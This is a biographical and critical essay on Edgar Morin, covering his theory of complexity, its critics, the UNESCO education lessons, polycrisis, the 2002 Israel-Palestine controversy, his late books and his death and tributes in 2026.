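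In *La Nature de la nature* (1977), Morin asks how atoms, stars and other organised things can arise in a universe that tends towards disorder. *La Vie de la vie* (1980) extends the question to living beings, which gain autonomy only by depending on their surroundings in more and more ways. *La Connaissance de la connaissance* (1986) covers the brain, the mind and the sources of our errors and illusions. In *Les Idées* (1991), he treats ideas, myths and gods as human creations that then acquire power over people. He also examines paradigms, the hidden rules that determine which ideas seem reasonable. In *L'Humanité de l'humanité* (2001), he tries to combine the separate knowledge of human beings found in the sciences and the humanities. *Éthique* (2004) considers how people in an individualistic society can restore the ties between them, given that good intentions do not guarantee good results.

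### Three principles

All this rests on three principles, which Morin summarized in a few pages of *Restricted Complexity, General Complexity*, a lecture he gave at Cerisy-la-Salle in Normandy in June 2005. His usual example is a society and its members, but a language and its speakers work just as well and are easier to picture.

By the dialogic principle, Morin meant that opposed forces can complement, compete with and fight one another at the same time, and that an organised thing may need all of them to exist, function and develop. French speakers need a shared grammar and vocabulary to understand each other, but they also have to break the rules, with slang, borrowings and mistakes, for the language to keep up with their lives. Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales explain that such an opposition dissolves at a higher level in Hegel's dialectic, as if slang and standard French merged into a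 new standard that kept something of both. For Morin the opposition persists. The dictionary admits a slang word, teenagers drop it and invent another, and this continuing conflict keeps the language going. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a Hegelian would also expect the new standard to run into new contradictions. But Morin gave up the assurance that the series leads somewhere, which was a major concession for a former Communist.

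A recursive loop is a process whose products are necessary for their own production. For example, people keep French in existence by speaking it, and children become speakers by learning it from the people around them. In simple feedback, an effect acts on its cause but does not produce it. When a room reaches 20 degrees, the thermostat turns the boiler off, but the heat does not build the boiler, and somebody had to choose the 20 degrees. Dicks (2019), in *Physics, philosophy and poetics at the end of the Groupe des Dix*, sees the recursive loop as Morin's main break with cybernetics. Cyberneticists studied systems that regulate themselves, which requires a goal, but they did not explain where the goal came from. Morin began instead with things that produce themselves without a blueprint, such as whirlpools and stars.

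The hologrammatic principle takes its name from the hologram, an image in which each point contains information about the whole object. Morin argues that the part is in the whole and the whole is also, in some way, in the part. Each cell contains the organism's entire genome, though it uses only a little of it. Similarly, each French speaker is one of the millions who make up the French-speaking world and carries the language in his or her head, though no speaker knows all the words.

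Plain holism, by contrast, explains the parts by the whole, which is "more than the sum of its parts". Morin agreed but added that the whole is also less than that sum, because organisation suppresses some of what the parts could do. For example, a baby can learn the sounds of any language, but most adults who grew up speaking French can no longer hear some of them. Anyone who looks only at the whole will miss what the parts have lost, so Morin, following Pascal, wanted investigators to keep moving between the parts and the whole.

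### The ecology of action

Morin drew a practical conclusion, which he called the ecology of action, from the loops. Once an act begins, other people and processes respond to it, and its course depends on them as well as on the person who began it. It therefore drifts from its purpose and sometimes ends in the opposite. That person has most control at the very beginning, and the later effects are the hardest to foresee.

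His examples in the lecture came from recent news and history. President Jacques Chirac had dissolved parliament to secure his majority, but the new majority was Socialist. He had then called a referendum to rally support, and lost it weeks before Morin spoke. Mikhail Gorbachev tried to save the Soviet Union by reforming it, but his reforms helped to break it up. The Aswan Dam in Egypt regulated the Nile and supplied electricity, but it also held back the silt that had fertilised the valley, and farmers left their fields for Cairo. Morin thought that people should treat a decision as a bet and keep revising their strategy, rather than follow a programme that fixes every step in advance. He did not conclude that Egypt should have done without the dam.

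The observation was not new, since the American sociologist Robert Merton had analysed the unanticipated consequences of action in 1936. The ecology of action also doesn't help predict which acts will have unintended results. Charles de Gaulle dissolved parliament too, in 1968, and won a landslide. Nor can a list of only failed plans show how often plans fail. The idea is still sound as a warning, and Morin, who had joined a party that promised to end exploitation, had reason to take it seriously.

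### Restricted and general complexity

By 2005 many scientists who had never read Morin were using the word "complexity". They built mathematical and computer models of systems with very many interacting parts, and their best-known centre was the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, founded in 1984. Morin called this approach "restricted complexity". He credited it with important advances in modelling and with bringing disciplines together, but he thought its practitioners remained loyal to classical science, which explains things by universal determinism, by reducing them to their elements and by separating them from one another. In his view, their search for "laws of complexity" kept complexity within classical science.

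General complexity, his own project, starts from the claim that every system is complex, even a water molecule, which has properties that neither hydrogen nor oxygen has alone. It therefore concerns the way people organise all their knowledge. Classical science reduces and separates, but Morin wanted investigators to connect things while still distinguishing them, and to include themselves in their account of what they study. He complained that the specialists dismissed this as "pure chattering, pure philosophy", though not all of them did. Carlos Gershenson, who translated the lecture into English, is a computer scientist who works on self-organising systems.

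The specialists had a point, though, because if every system is complex, calling one complex doesn't distinguish it from any other. A researcher with a restricted definition can at least say that one system is more complex than another. Morin knew the danger. A reading guide, *La « Méthode » d'Edgar Morin* (2008), quotes him on how bracing it is to tear oneself away from "the master word that explains everything".

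### Models or metaphors?

Carlos Reynoso, an anthropologist at the University of Buenos Aires, has pressed this objection hardest. In *Science of complexity vs. complex thinking*, Viguri Axpe (2019) explains that Reynoso judges Morin's work by the conceptual rigour of the complexity sciences, mainly in two books from 2006 and 2009. The title of the second, *Modelos o metáforas* ("Models or Metaphors"), sums up the critique. Someone modelling how a slang word spreads, for example, has to specify how many speakers there are, how often they meet and how likely each is to copy the others. The model then produces a curve, which can be wrong. The statement that speakers make the language that makes them is true and worth remembering, but no recording of actual speech could contradict it.

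Morin's use of the sciences also supports such criticism. In the Cerisy lecture he says that the principle of the excluded middle forbids a thing to be both A and not A, but that is the principle of non-contradiction. The excluded middle says that a thing must be one or the other. His counterexample is that Spinoza was both Jewish and not Jewish, but the paradox disappears once one separates Spinoza's origins from his standing with the synagogue that expelled him. He credits Enrico Fermi with working out the structure of the atom in the 1930s, which others had largely done before him. More seriously, he cites Alain Aspect's experiments on entangled particles and says that we must recognise the same inseparability in history and society. Experiments on particles are no evidence about societies. Citing them only adds prestige to the claim, though societies may well be inseparable because of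 trade, law and war.

Morin's defenders say that the critics have misread him. In a 2011 article answering Reynoso, Solana argues that several critics attack theses Morin never held, sometimes in defence of positions he did hold. The lecture supports Solana on one point, because Morin says there that it is an error to look to complexity for a method that "can be applied automatically". He was therefore not promising a rival set of models that he then failed to deliver. But Morin also holds that a theory must stay open to refutation, and his defenders have yet to say what would refute complex thought.

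While Reynoso finds Morin not scientific enough, the Swedish historian of ideas Bosse Holmqvist thinks he trusted science too much. *¿Una nueva ciencia?* (Holmqvist, 2022) summarises a book that Holmqvist based on his doctoral thesis and published in 1993, when only four volumes of *La Méthode* had appeared. Morin insists that all knowledge depends on the society that produces it, and he criticises classical science and cybernetics on those grounds. Holmqvist argues that he nevertheless takes over results from systems theory and research on self-organisation without asking the same questions about them, and that by the third volume he was calling more for additions to the old science than for a new one.

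Holmqvist also doubts that Morin learned his main ideas from science. The pairing of order and disorder closely resembles that of orthodoxy and marginality in *Autocritique*, and "disorder" plays the role that Hegel's "negation" had played earlier. This is convincing, but it harms Morin less than Holmqvist supposes. Morin said openly that his dialogic came from Hegel and Marx, and an idea that begins in politics can still be true of chemistry. The argument about biology is stronger. Morin describes the brain as a federation of regions and an ecosystem as a complex republic, and then recommends a society organised on the same lines. The political lesson he draws from nature was already present in the terms he used to describe it.

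### Using the method

Morin called complexity a set of principles that help an independent mind, and *La Méthode* gives researchers no procedure to follow. He summed up his advice as "help yourself and the complexity will help you". His most useful illustration is a translator who meets a word with several meanings. Because a dictionary can't settle which is right, the translator goes back and forth between the word, the sentence and the whole text until one meaning fits. Morin also cites Jane Goodall, who patiently watched chimpanzees in the wild and discovered personalities, friendships and rivalries that nobody had seen in a cage. He concludes from this that observation is superior to experiment, but that goes too far, because nobody could have learned what the Gardners had reported at Royaumont by watching wild chimpanzees.

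The linguist Jérémi Sauvage, who studies how children learn to speak, told CNRS News that he uses the method to take a "side step" away from his own data and look at the problem from the standpoint of psychoanalysis or the behavioural sciences, even though this makes everything harder. This effect on a scientist's work is probably typical. The method leads researchers to ask what surrounds an object, what it helps to produce and how the observer affects it. But it gives no rule for choosing between two disciplines that disagree, or for deciding when to stop. Since everything connects with everything else, every study has to leave out some connections, and Morin offers little beyond the researcher's own judgement for deciding which ones.

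### A disappointing reception

The first volume did well and was translated into thirteen languages. Gauthey and colleagues report, from Morin's preface to the 2007 boxed set, that the press ignored the next four and intellectuals were indifferent to them. His style cannot have helped. He admitted that many readers had found "auto-géno-phéno-égo-éco-organisation", his term for what living things do, ridiculous, and even Piattelli-Palmarini thought such formulas excessive. At a hundred, Morin was still disappointed by the influence of what he considered his major work. Leonardo Rodríguez Zoya, who teaches research methods in Buenos Aires, complained to CNRS News that people in Latin America, by contrast, saw Morin as a friend first and a thinker second, which made it hard to criticise his ideas and so to develop them.

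English readers had little chance to form an opinion of *La Méthode*. The bibliography of *Complexity and Philosophy* dates the translation of the first volume to 1992, fifteen years after the original, and most of the other five never appeared in English. In the same year, the science writer M. Mitchell Waldrop published *Complexity*, a popular book on the new science of order and chaos. English readers therefore already knew the word "complexity" in its restricted sense by the time they encountered Morin's general one.

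## UNESCO, public controversy and the last decades, 1990–2026

### Seven lessons for UNESCO

In the late 1990s, with two volumes of *La Méthode* still to write, Morin tried to bring complex thought into schools. Claude Allègre, the French education minister, asked him to chair a council on what lycées should teach, and in March 1998 Morin brought specialists together for a series of conferences on how to connect their subjects. The ministry never reorganised the curriculum along those lines.

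UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, was meanwhile running a programme on education for a sustainable future. Its director-general, Federico Mayor, wanted Morin's view of what such an education should contain, and in 1999 the agency published Morin's answer as *Seven Complex Lessons in Education for the Future*. "Lessons" is a slightly misleading translation because it suggests units of a course. The French title has *savoirs*, kinds of knowledge, and Morin meant seven things that schools neglected in every subject.

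The first lesson is about error. Morin thought schools taught pupils many facts but rarely taught them how perception, memory, wishful thinking and inherited ideas mislead people, including educated ones. The second is to put facts in context, since a figure for a country's exports means little to someone who knows nothing else about the country. The third is the human condition, which schools divide between biology, history and literature without connecting them. The fourth is the common fate of everyone on Earth since the voyages of the sixteenth century linked the continents. The fifth prepares pupils for uncertainty by teaching them about events that nobody expected and about ways of acting when the outcome is unknown. The sixth is understanding other people, which includes studying the origins of racism and contempt. The last is an ethics for beings who are at once individuals, members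 of a society and members of a species, and Morin used it to argue for democracy and for a citizenship of the Earth.

The lessons on error and uncertainty come directly from Morin's life and are the easiest to use. A history teacher can, for example, ask a class what people in 1928 expected of the next ten years. The lesson on understanding others is hard to object to, but teaching it is difficult. Morin did not say what a school should drop to make room for it, or how a teacher could tell whether pupils had learned it.

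UNESCO also named an itinerant chair of complex thought after him, hosted by the Universidad del Salvador in Buenos Aires, whose staff organised courses and conferences at Latin American universities. Many readers of the seven lessons were teacher trainers in the same region, and Brazilian educators held an international conference on the lessons in Fortaleza in 2010. There is much less evidence that the lessons changed what children learned. After Morin's death, UNESCO called his work on the future of education a landmark, though it had commissioned the work itself. The Augusta-Margaret River Times reproduced UNESCO's post in *Influential French philosopher Morin dies at age 104* (2026).

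### Polycrisis

The lesson about a common fate drew on *Terre-Patrie* ("Homeland Earth", 1993), which Morin wrote with Anne Brigitte Kern. Scholars usually trace to this book the word "polycrisis", meaning a set of crises that feed one another, so that none can be understood or solved alone. Morin and Kern argued that the world's most important problem was the way its problems were tangled together, and they rejected attempts to single out population, poverty or the environment.

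The word became common much later. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, used it in 2016 to describe the European Union's troubles over debt, refugees and Brexit, and the historian Adam Tooze popularized it in 2022. In 2024 the interviewer in Politique Internationale's *Polycrises and the quest for a 'new way'* told Morin that the concept he had coined had never been so pervasive.

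Morin gave his own short account in *Le Monde* that January, in *Le progrès des connaissances a suscité une régression de la pensée* ("The progress of knowledge has caused a regression of thought", 2024). He opened by asking whether it was "midnight in the century", as the writer Victor Serge had put it in 1939. He argued that the uncontrolled pursuit of profit damages the environment and widens inequality, that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza make the other crises worse, and that the rivalry between the United States, Russia and China keeps them all going. He thought specialists could not see this because each knew only one part of it.

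To call several simultaneous crises a polycrisis, one has to show how each worsens the others. Juncker's list hardly did this, and Morin's article does it only in outline. The claim that no crisis can be solved alone is also doubtful. In 1987, during the Cold War, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they did not have to reform the world economy first. The idea of a polycrisis is useful for spotting remedies that will make something else worse, but less so for a government deciding where to start.

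Morin's remedy was a "politics of civilisation", which he and the political scientist Sami Naïr set out in a 1997 book of that name. They wanted the state to care about how well people live with one another as well as how much they have. President Nicolas Sarkozy took up the phrase at the end of 2007. According to Le Figaro's *Edgar Morin, a humanist of complexity, has died* (2026), the government used the phrase for only a while, and Morin disowned its version of the idea.

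### "Israël-Palestine: le cancer"

Naïr also co-wrote "Israël-Palestine: le cancer" with Morin and the writer Danièle Sallenave. *Le Monde* published the article in June 2002, during the second Palestinian uprising. They argued that a people with a long history of persecution had come to oppress another. Duchêne, in *Edgar Morin, France's 'intellectual grandfather', dies aged 104*, quotes the sentence that caused most of the controversy: "the Jews who were humiliated, scorned and persecuted humiliate, scorn and persecute the Palestinians". The article also compared the Palestinians' confinement to the ghetto.

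Two associations, France-Israël and Avocats sans frontières, sued the authors and the newspaper for racial defamation and for justifying terrorism. A court in Nanterre dismissed the suit in May 2004. A year later the appeal court in Versailles found two passages racially defamatory and awarded the associations a symbolic euro each. In July 2006 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, overturned that judgment for good. It held that the passages, part of an article criticising Israeli policy, expressed an opinion in a debate of ideas and did not accuse Jews as a whole of any specific act. The appeal court's finding was racial defamation, although Duchêne writes that Morin was at first convicted of antisemitism.

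The ruling established that the article was lawful, but not that it was fair. By making "the Jews" the subject of both halves of the sentence, the article turned a charge against a government and an army into one against a people. The Jews who had suffered in the ghettos of Europe were mostly not the people governing the West Bank in 2002, and many of those governing it had critics among their own citizens. Morin seems to have noticed the problem. When he returned to the thought in an article of January 2024, he wrote that the descendants of a persecuted people "can" become persecutors, which he called a tragic lesson of history. In the same article he told readers never to hold a whole people or ethnic group responsible, and described Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 as a massacre.

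Le Figaro reports that some critics also accused Morin of refusing to see the return of antisemitism in France, and of playing down the danger of Islamism because he idealised medieval Muslim Spain. They could point to his two books of conversations with the Islamic scholar Tariq Ramadan, published in 2014 and 2017. When women later accused Ramadan of rape, which he denied, Morin would not comment. Lurcat's *Edgar Morin, figure de l'intellectuel médiatique anti-israélien* goes further and attributes to Morin a constant loathing of Israel, which it links to a broader complaint that the media tempt intellectuals to say whatever will please. That is an unconvincing explanation for an article that brought Morin four years in court. The charge about antisemitism deserves more attention, because Morin had already underrated antisemitism at Orléans.

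Morin answered in *Le Monde moderne et la question juive* ("The Modern World and the Jewish Question", 2006), where he distinguished between hostility to Judaism as a religion, hatred of Jews as a race, and opposition to Israel. The distinction is sound, though people can hold all three views at once or use one to disguise another. During the case, some of his opponents called him a "self-hating Jew", which Duchêne says won him sympathy from fellow academics. Morin insisted that he was also "French, Mediterranean and a citizen of the world".

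### Honours and doubts

The case did no lasting harm to his reputation. By 2013 Morin, who had never written a doctoral thesis, held honorary doctorates from 21 universities. Six were in Italy and at least seven in Latin America, but none were in Britain or the United States. A Mexican university, the Multiversidad Mundo Real Edgar Morin, and an institute of complex thought at the Ricardo Palma University in Lima are named after him. France gave him the Grand Cross, the highest rank of its Legion of Honour, in July 2021.

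Admiration on this scale discourages criticism. Leonardo Rodríguez Zoya complained to CNRS News that Latin Americans found it hard to criticise a friend. Naming an institute after Morin while he was alive did not make criticism easier.

Le Figaro reports that sceptics in France, above all Bourdieu, saw Morin as a tireless commentator rather than a decisive thinker. The newspaper also asks whether his increasingly alarmed books bore out Michel Foucault's old complaint that intellectuals like Sartre presumed to have a message for everyone. Bourdieu died in January 2002, so he can't have been judging the books of Morin's last twenty years. Foucault's complaint fits the later Morin better than the author of the field studies, which offered no universal message. In his later years Morin commented on heatwaves, pensions, riots and wars, and he had done no research of his own on most of these subjects.

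### The centenary

On 2 July 2021, six days before his hundredth birthday, Morin gave a lecture at UNESCO in Paris that the agency broadcast online. Martínes Torrijos (2021) gives its title as "My Path". On his birthday, President Emmanuel Macron received him at the Élysée Palace and praised him as a universal thinker.

Morin ended the lecture with a warning about transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome ageing and the limits of the mind by technical means. As a young man he had expected science to conquer death, but according to CNRS News he now called the promise of immortality a new myth. He thought it would serve an "augmented" human, who gives up creativity and freedom in a constant search for more power, profit and control. He wanted an "improved" human instead, who would use the same extraordinary technology to improve lives, relationships, education and culture, and to protect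 the environment. He added that this did not mean dreaming of a different society, because each person's journey is part of a much larger one that nobody can predict.

His remarks on artificial intelligence in the following years concern political power. In July 2023 he told *La Repubblica* that democracy was in retreat in Europe and that information technology and artificial intelligence made possible a "society of control and submission" (Ginori, 2023). In January 2024 he called such societies "neo-totalitarian", and in *Politique Internationale* he listed smartphones, e-mail and facial recognition, in addition to the police, as their means of control. He connected this with an older worry that calculation was driving out thought and could not grasp human realities.

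### The late books

Morin published about twenty books in his last ten years, many of them short, and the same few arguments recur. *Leçons d'un siècle de vie* ("Lessons from a Century of Life", 2021) continues the self-criticism he had begun in 1959. He admitted two great political mistakes, his pacifism in the face of Hitler and his support for Stalin, and confessed to having been a poor son and father. He contrasted these failings with what he called the poetry of life, meaning love, friendship, art and celebration, as opposed to the prose of things one merely has to put up with. He had first distinguished living from surviving while in the Resistance, and at 101 he told Elola (2023) in *El País* that prose was only survival.

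*Réveillons-nous !* ("Let's Wake Up!", 2022) is a manifesto. Ara's *Edgar Morin, one of the most influential intellectuals of the 20th century* (2026) describes how Morin set a humanist politics against the "calm inhumanity" that lets people drown at sea. He traced the extreme form of this inhumanity to a European habit of religious and ethnic purification, from the wars of religion to the colonial empires, and so saw the far right as part of European history. In the spring of 2023 he told Elola that Marine Le Pen's National Rally might well come to power legally and govern in an authoritarian way. In Libération's *Edgar Morin : «L'heure d'une nouvelle résistance est venue»* (2024), days before the second round of the 2024 parliamentary election, he called for "oases of fraternity" in case the party won, but it came third in seats.

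His most disputed late book was *De guerre en guerre* ("From War to War", 2023), on Ukraine. Pictures of ruined buildings had reminded him of Hamburg and Mannheim, which he had seen in 1945. He argued that even a war fought for a good cause involves evil, because each side lies about the enemy and hides its own crimes. He told Elola that Russia was guilty of the invasion, but that the French had "beatified" Ukraine and knew about Russian actions mainly from Ukrainians. He blamed American as well as Russian imperialism and said NATO's expansion had played a large part in the events that led to the war. He suggested a settlement in which Ukraine would be sovereign, militarily neutral and inside the European Union, with a compromise over Crimea and shared use of the minerals of the Donbas, the eastern industrial region.

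Elola objected that this meant concessions to an invader. Morin replied that compromise becomes possible when two armies are evenly matched, and noted that most people in Crimea were Russian. But ethnic origin is a poor guide to what people want. In the December 1991 referendum, a majority in Crimea voted for Ukrainian independence, as did more than four fifths of voters in the two Donbas regions. Morin also said little about what would stop Russia from attacking a neutral Ukraine again. He knew that he would be called a Putinist and published anyway. He had taken a similar line on Algeria in 1960, when he preferred negotiation to a text that many of his friends were signing. Yet he counted his pacifism of the 1930s among his great mistakes, and he might have explained more fully why the argument for compromise was better this time. His warning about wartime propaganda is valid even if one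 rejects the peace plan.

In 2024 Morin published *L'Année a perdu son printemps* ("The Year Has Lost Its Spring"), a novel he had written just after the war. He told *Politique Internationale* that the title came from thinking of his friends in the Resistance who were killed or died in deportation.

In his last book, *Y a-t-il des leçons de l'histoire ?* (2025), Morin asks whether anyone can learn from history. According to The Jewish Chronicle, he approached the question through his own life. He gave part of his answer in the interview in Politique Internationale, where he said that tragedies differ but governments and peoples sleepwalk into each of them. He had used the same image for the defeated Germans in 1946. The other part of his answer was that the improbable happens. In January 2024 he reminded readers that the first members of the Resistance had no foreseeable hope in 1940, and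 said that people should now resist "with or without hope". He knew that one lucky escape doesn't show that escapes are likely, and he expected catastrophe, but he used 1940 to argue that people should not wait for good odds before they act.

### Death and tributes

He gave *Le Monde* a last long interview in the spring of 2026, less than two months before he died. *Ara* quotes him as saying that "the only hope is the improbable" and that he still believed in humanity despite doubting it. He said that a catastrophe was already under way, that Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu were contributing to it, and that authoritarian rule was returning across the world. *Ara* finds this more pessimistic than *Réveillons-nous !*, and it is, but he had already written in the January 2024 article that it seemed too late to change course.

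Morin died in Paris on 29 May 2026. His wife, the sociologist Sabah Abouessalam, announced his death the next day and said he had remained attentive to the world until the end. *The New York Times*, quoted in Shelf Awareness' *Obituary Note* (2026), called him the last survivor of a generation of intellectuals shaped by the Occupation and said this gave his words a "distinct moral authority" in France.

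Politicians on the left and right praised him. Duchêne quotes the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who remembered Morin's protests over Gaza, and the conservative former foreign minister Dominique de Villepin. The Socialist former president François Hollande, who had published a book of conversations with Morin, came closest to Morin's view of himself when he spoke of a man "stumbling at times, always correcting himself".

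On 3 June the state honoured Morin in a courtyard of Les Invalides, with Hollande and the Moroccan head of government, Aziz Akhannouch, among the guests. Paponaud (2026) reports in *Tribute to Edgar Morin* that Macron spoke for about a quarter of an hour in front of a large smiling portrait. Macron said that for Morin, truth never came from a single side and commitment could not mean falling into line. In 2023 Morin had told Ginori that Macron's pension reform was a mistake and that the president had failed to open the new political path he had promised, though Morin found the insults against Macron odious. Morin is buried in the Montparnasse cemetery in Paris.
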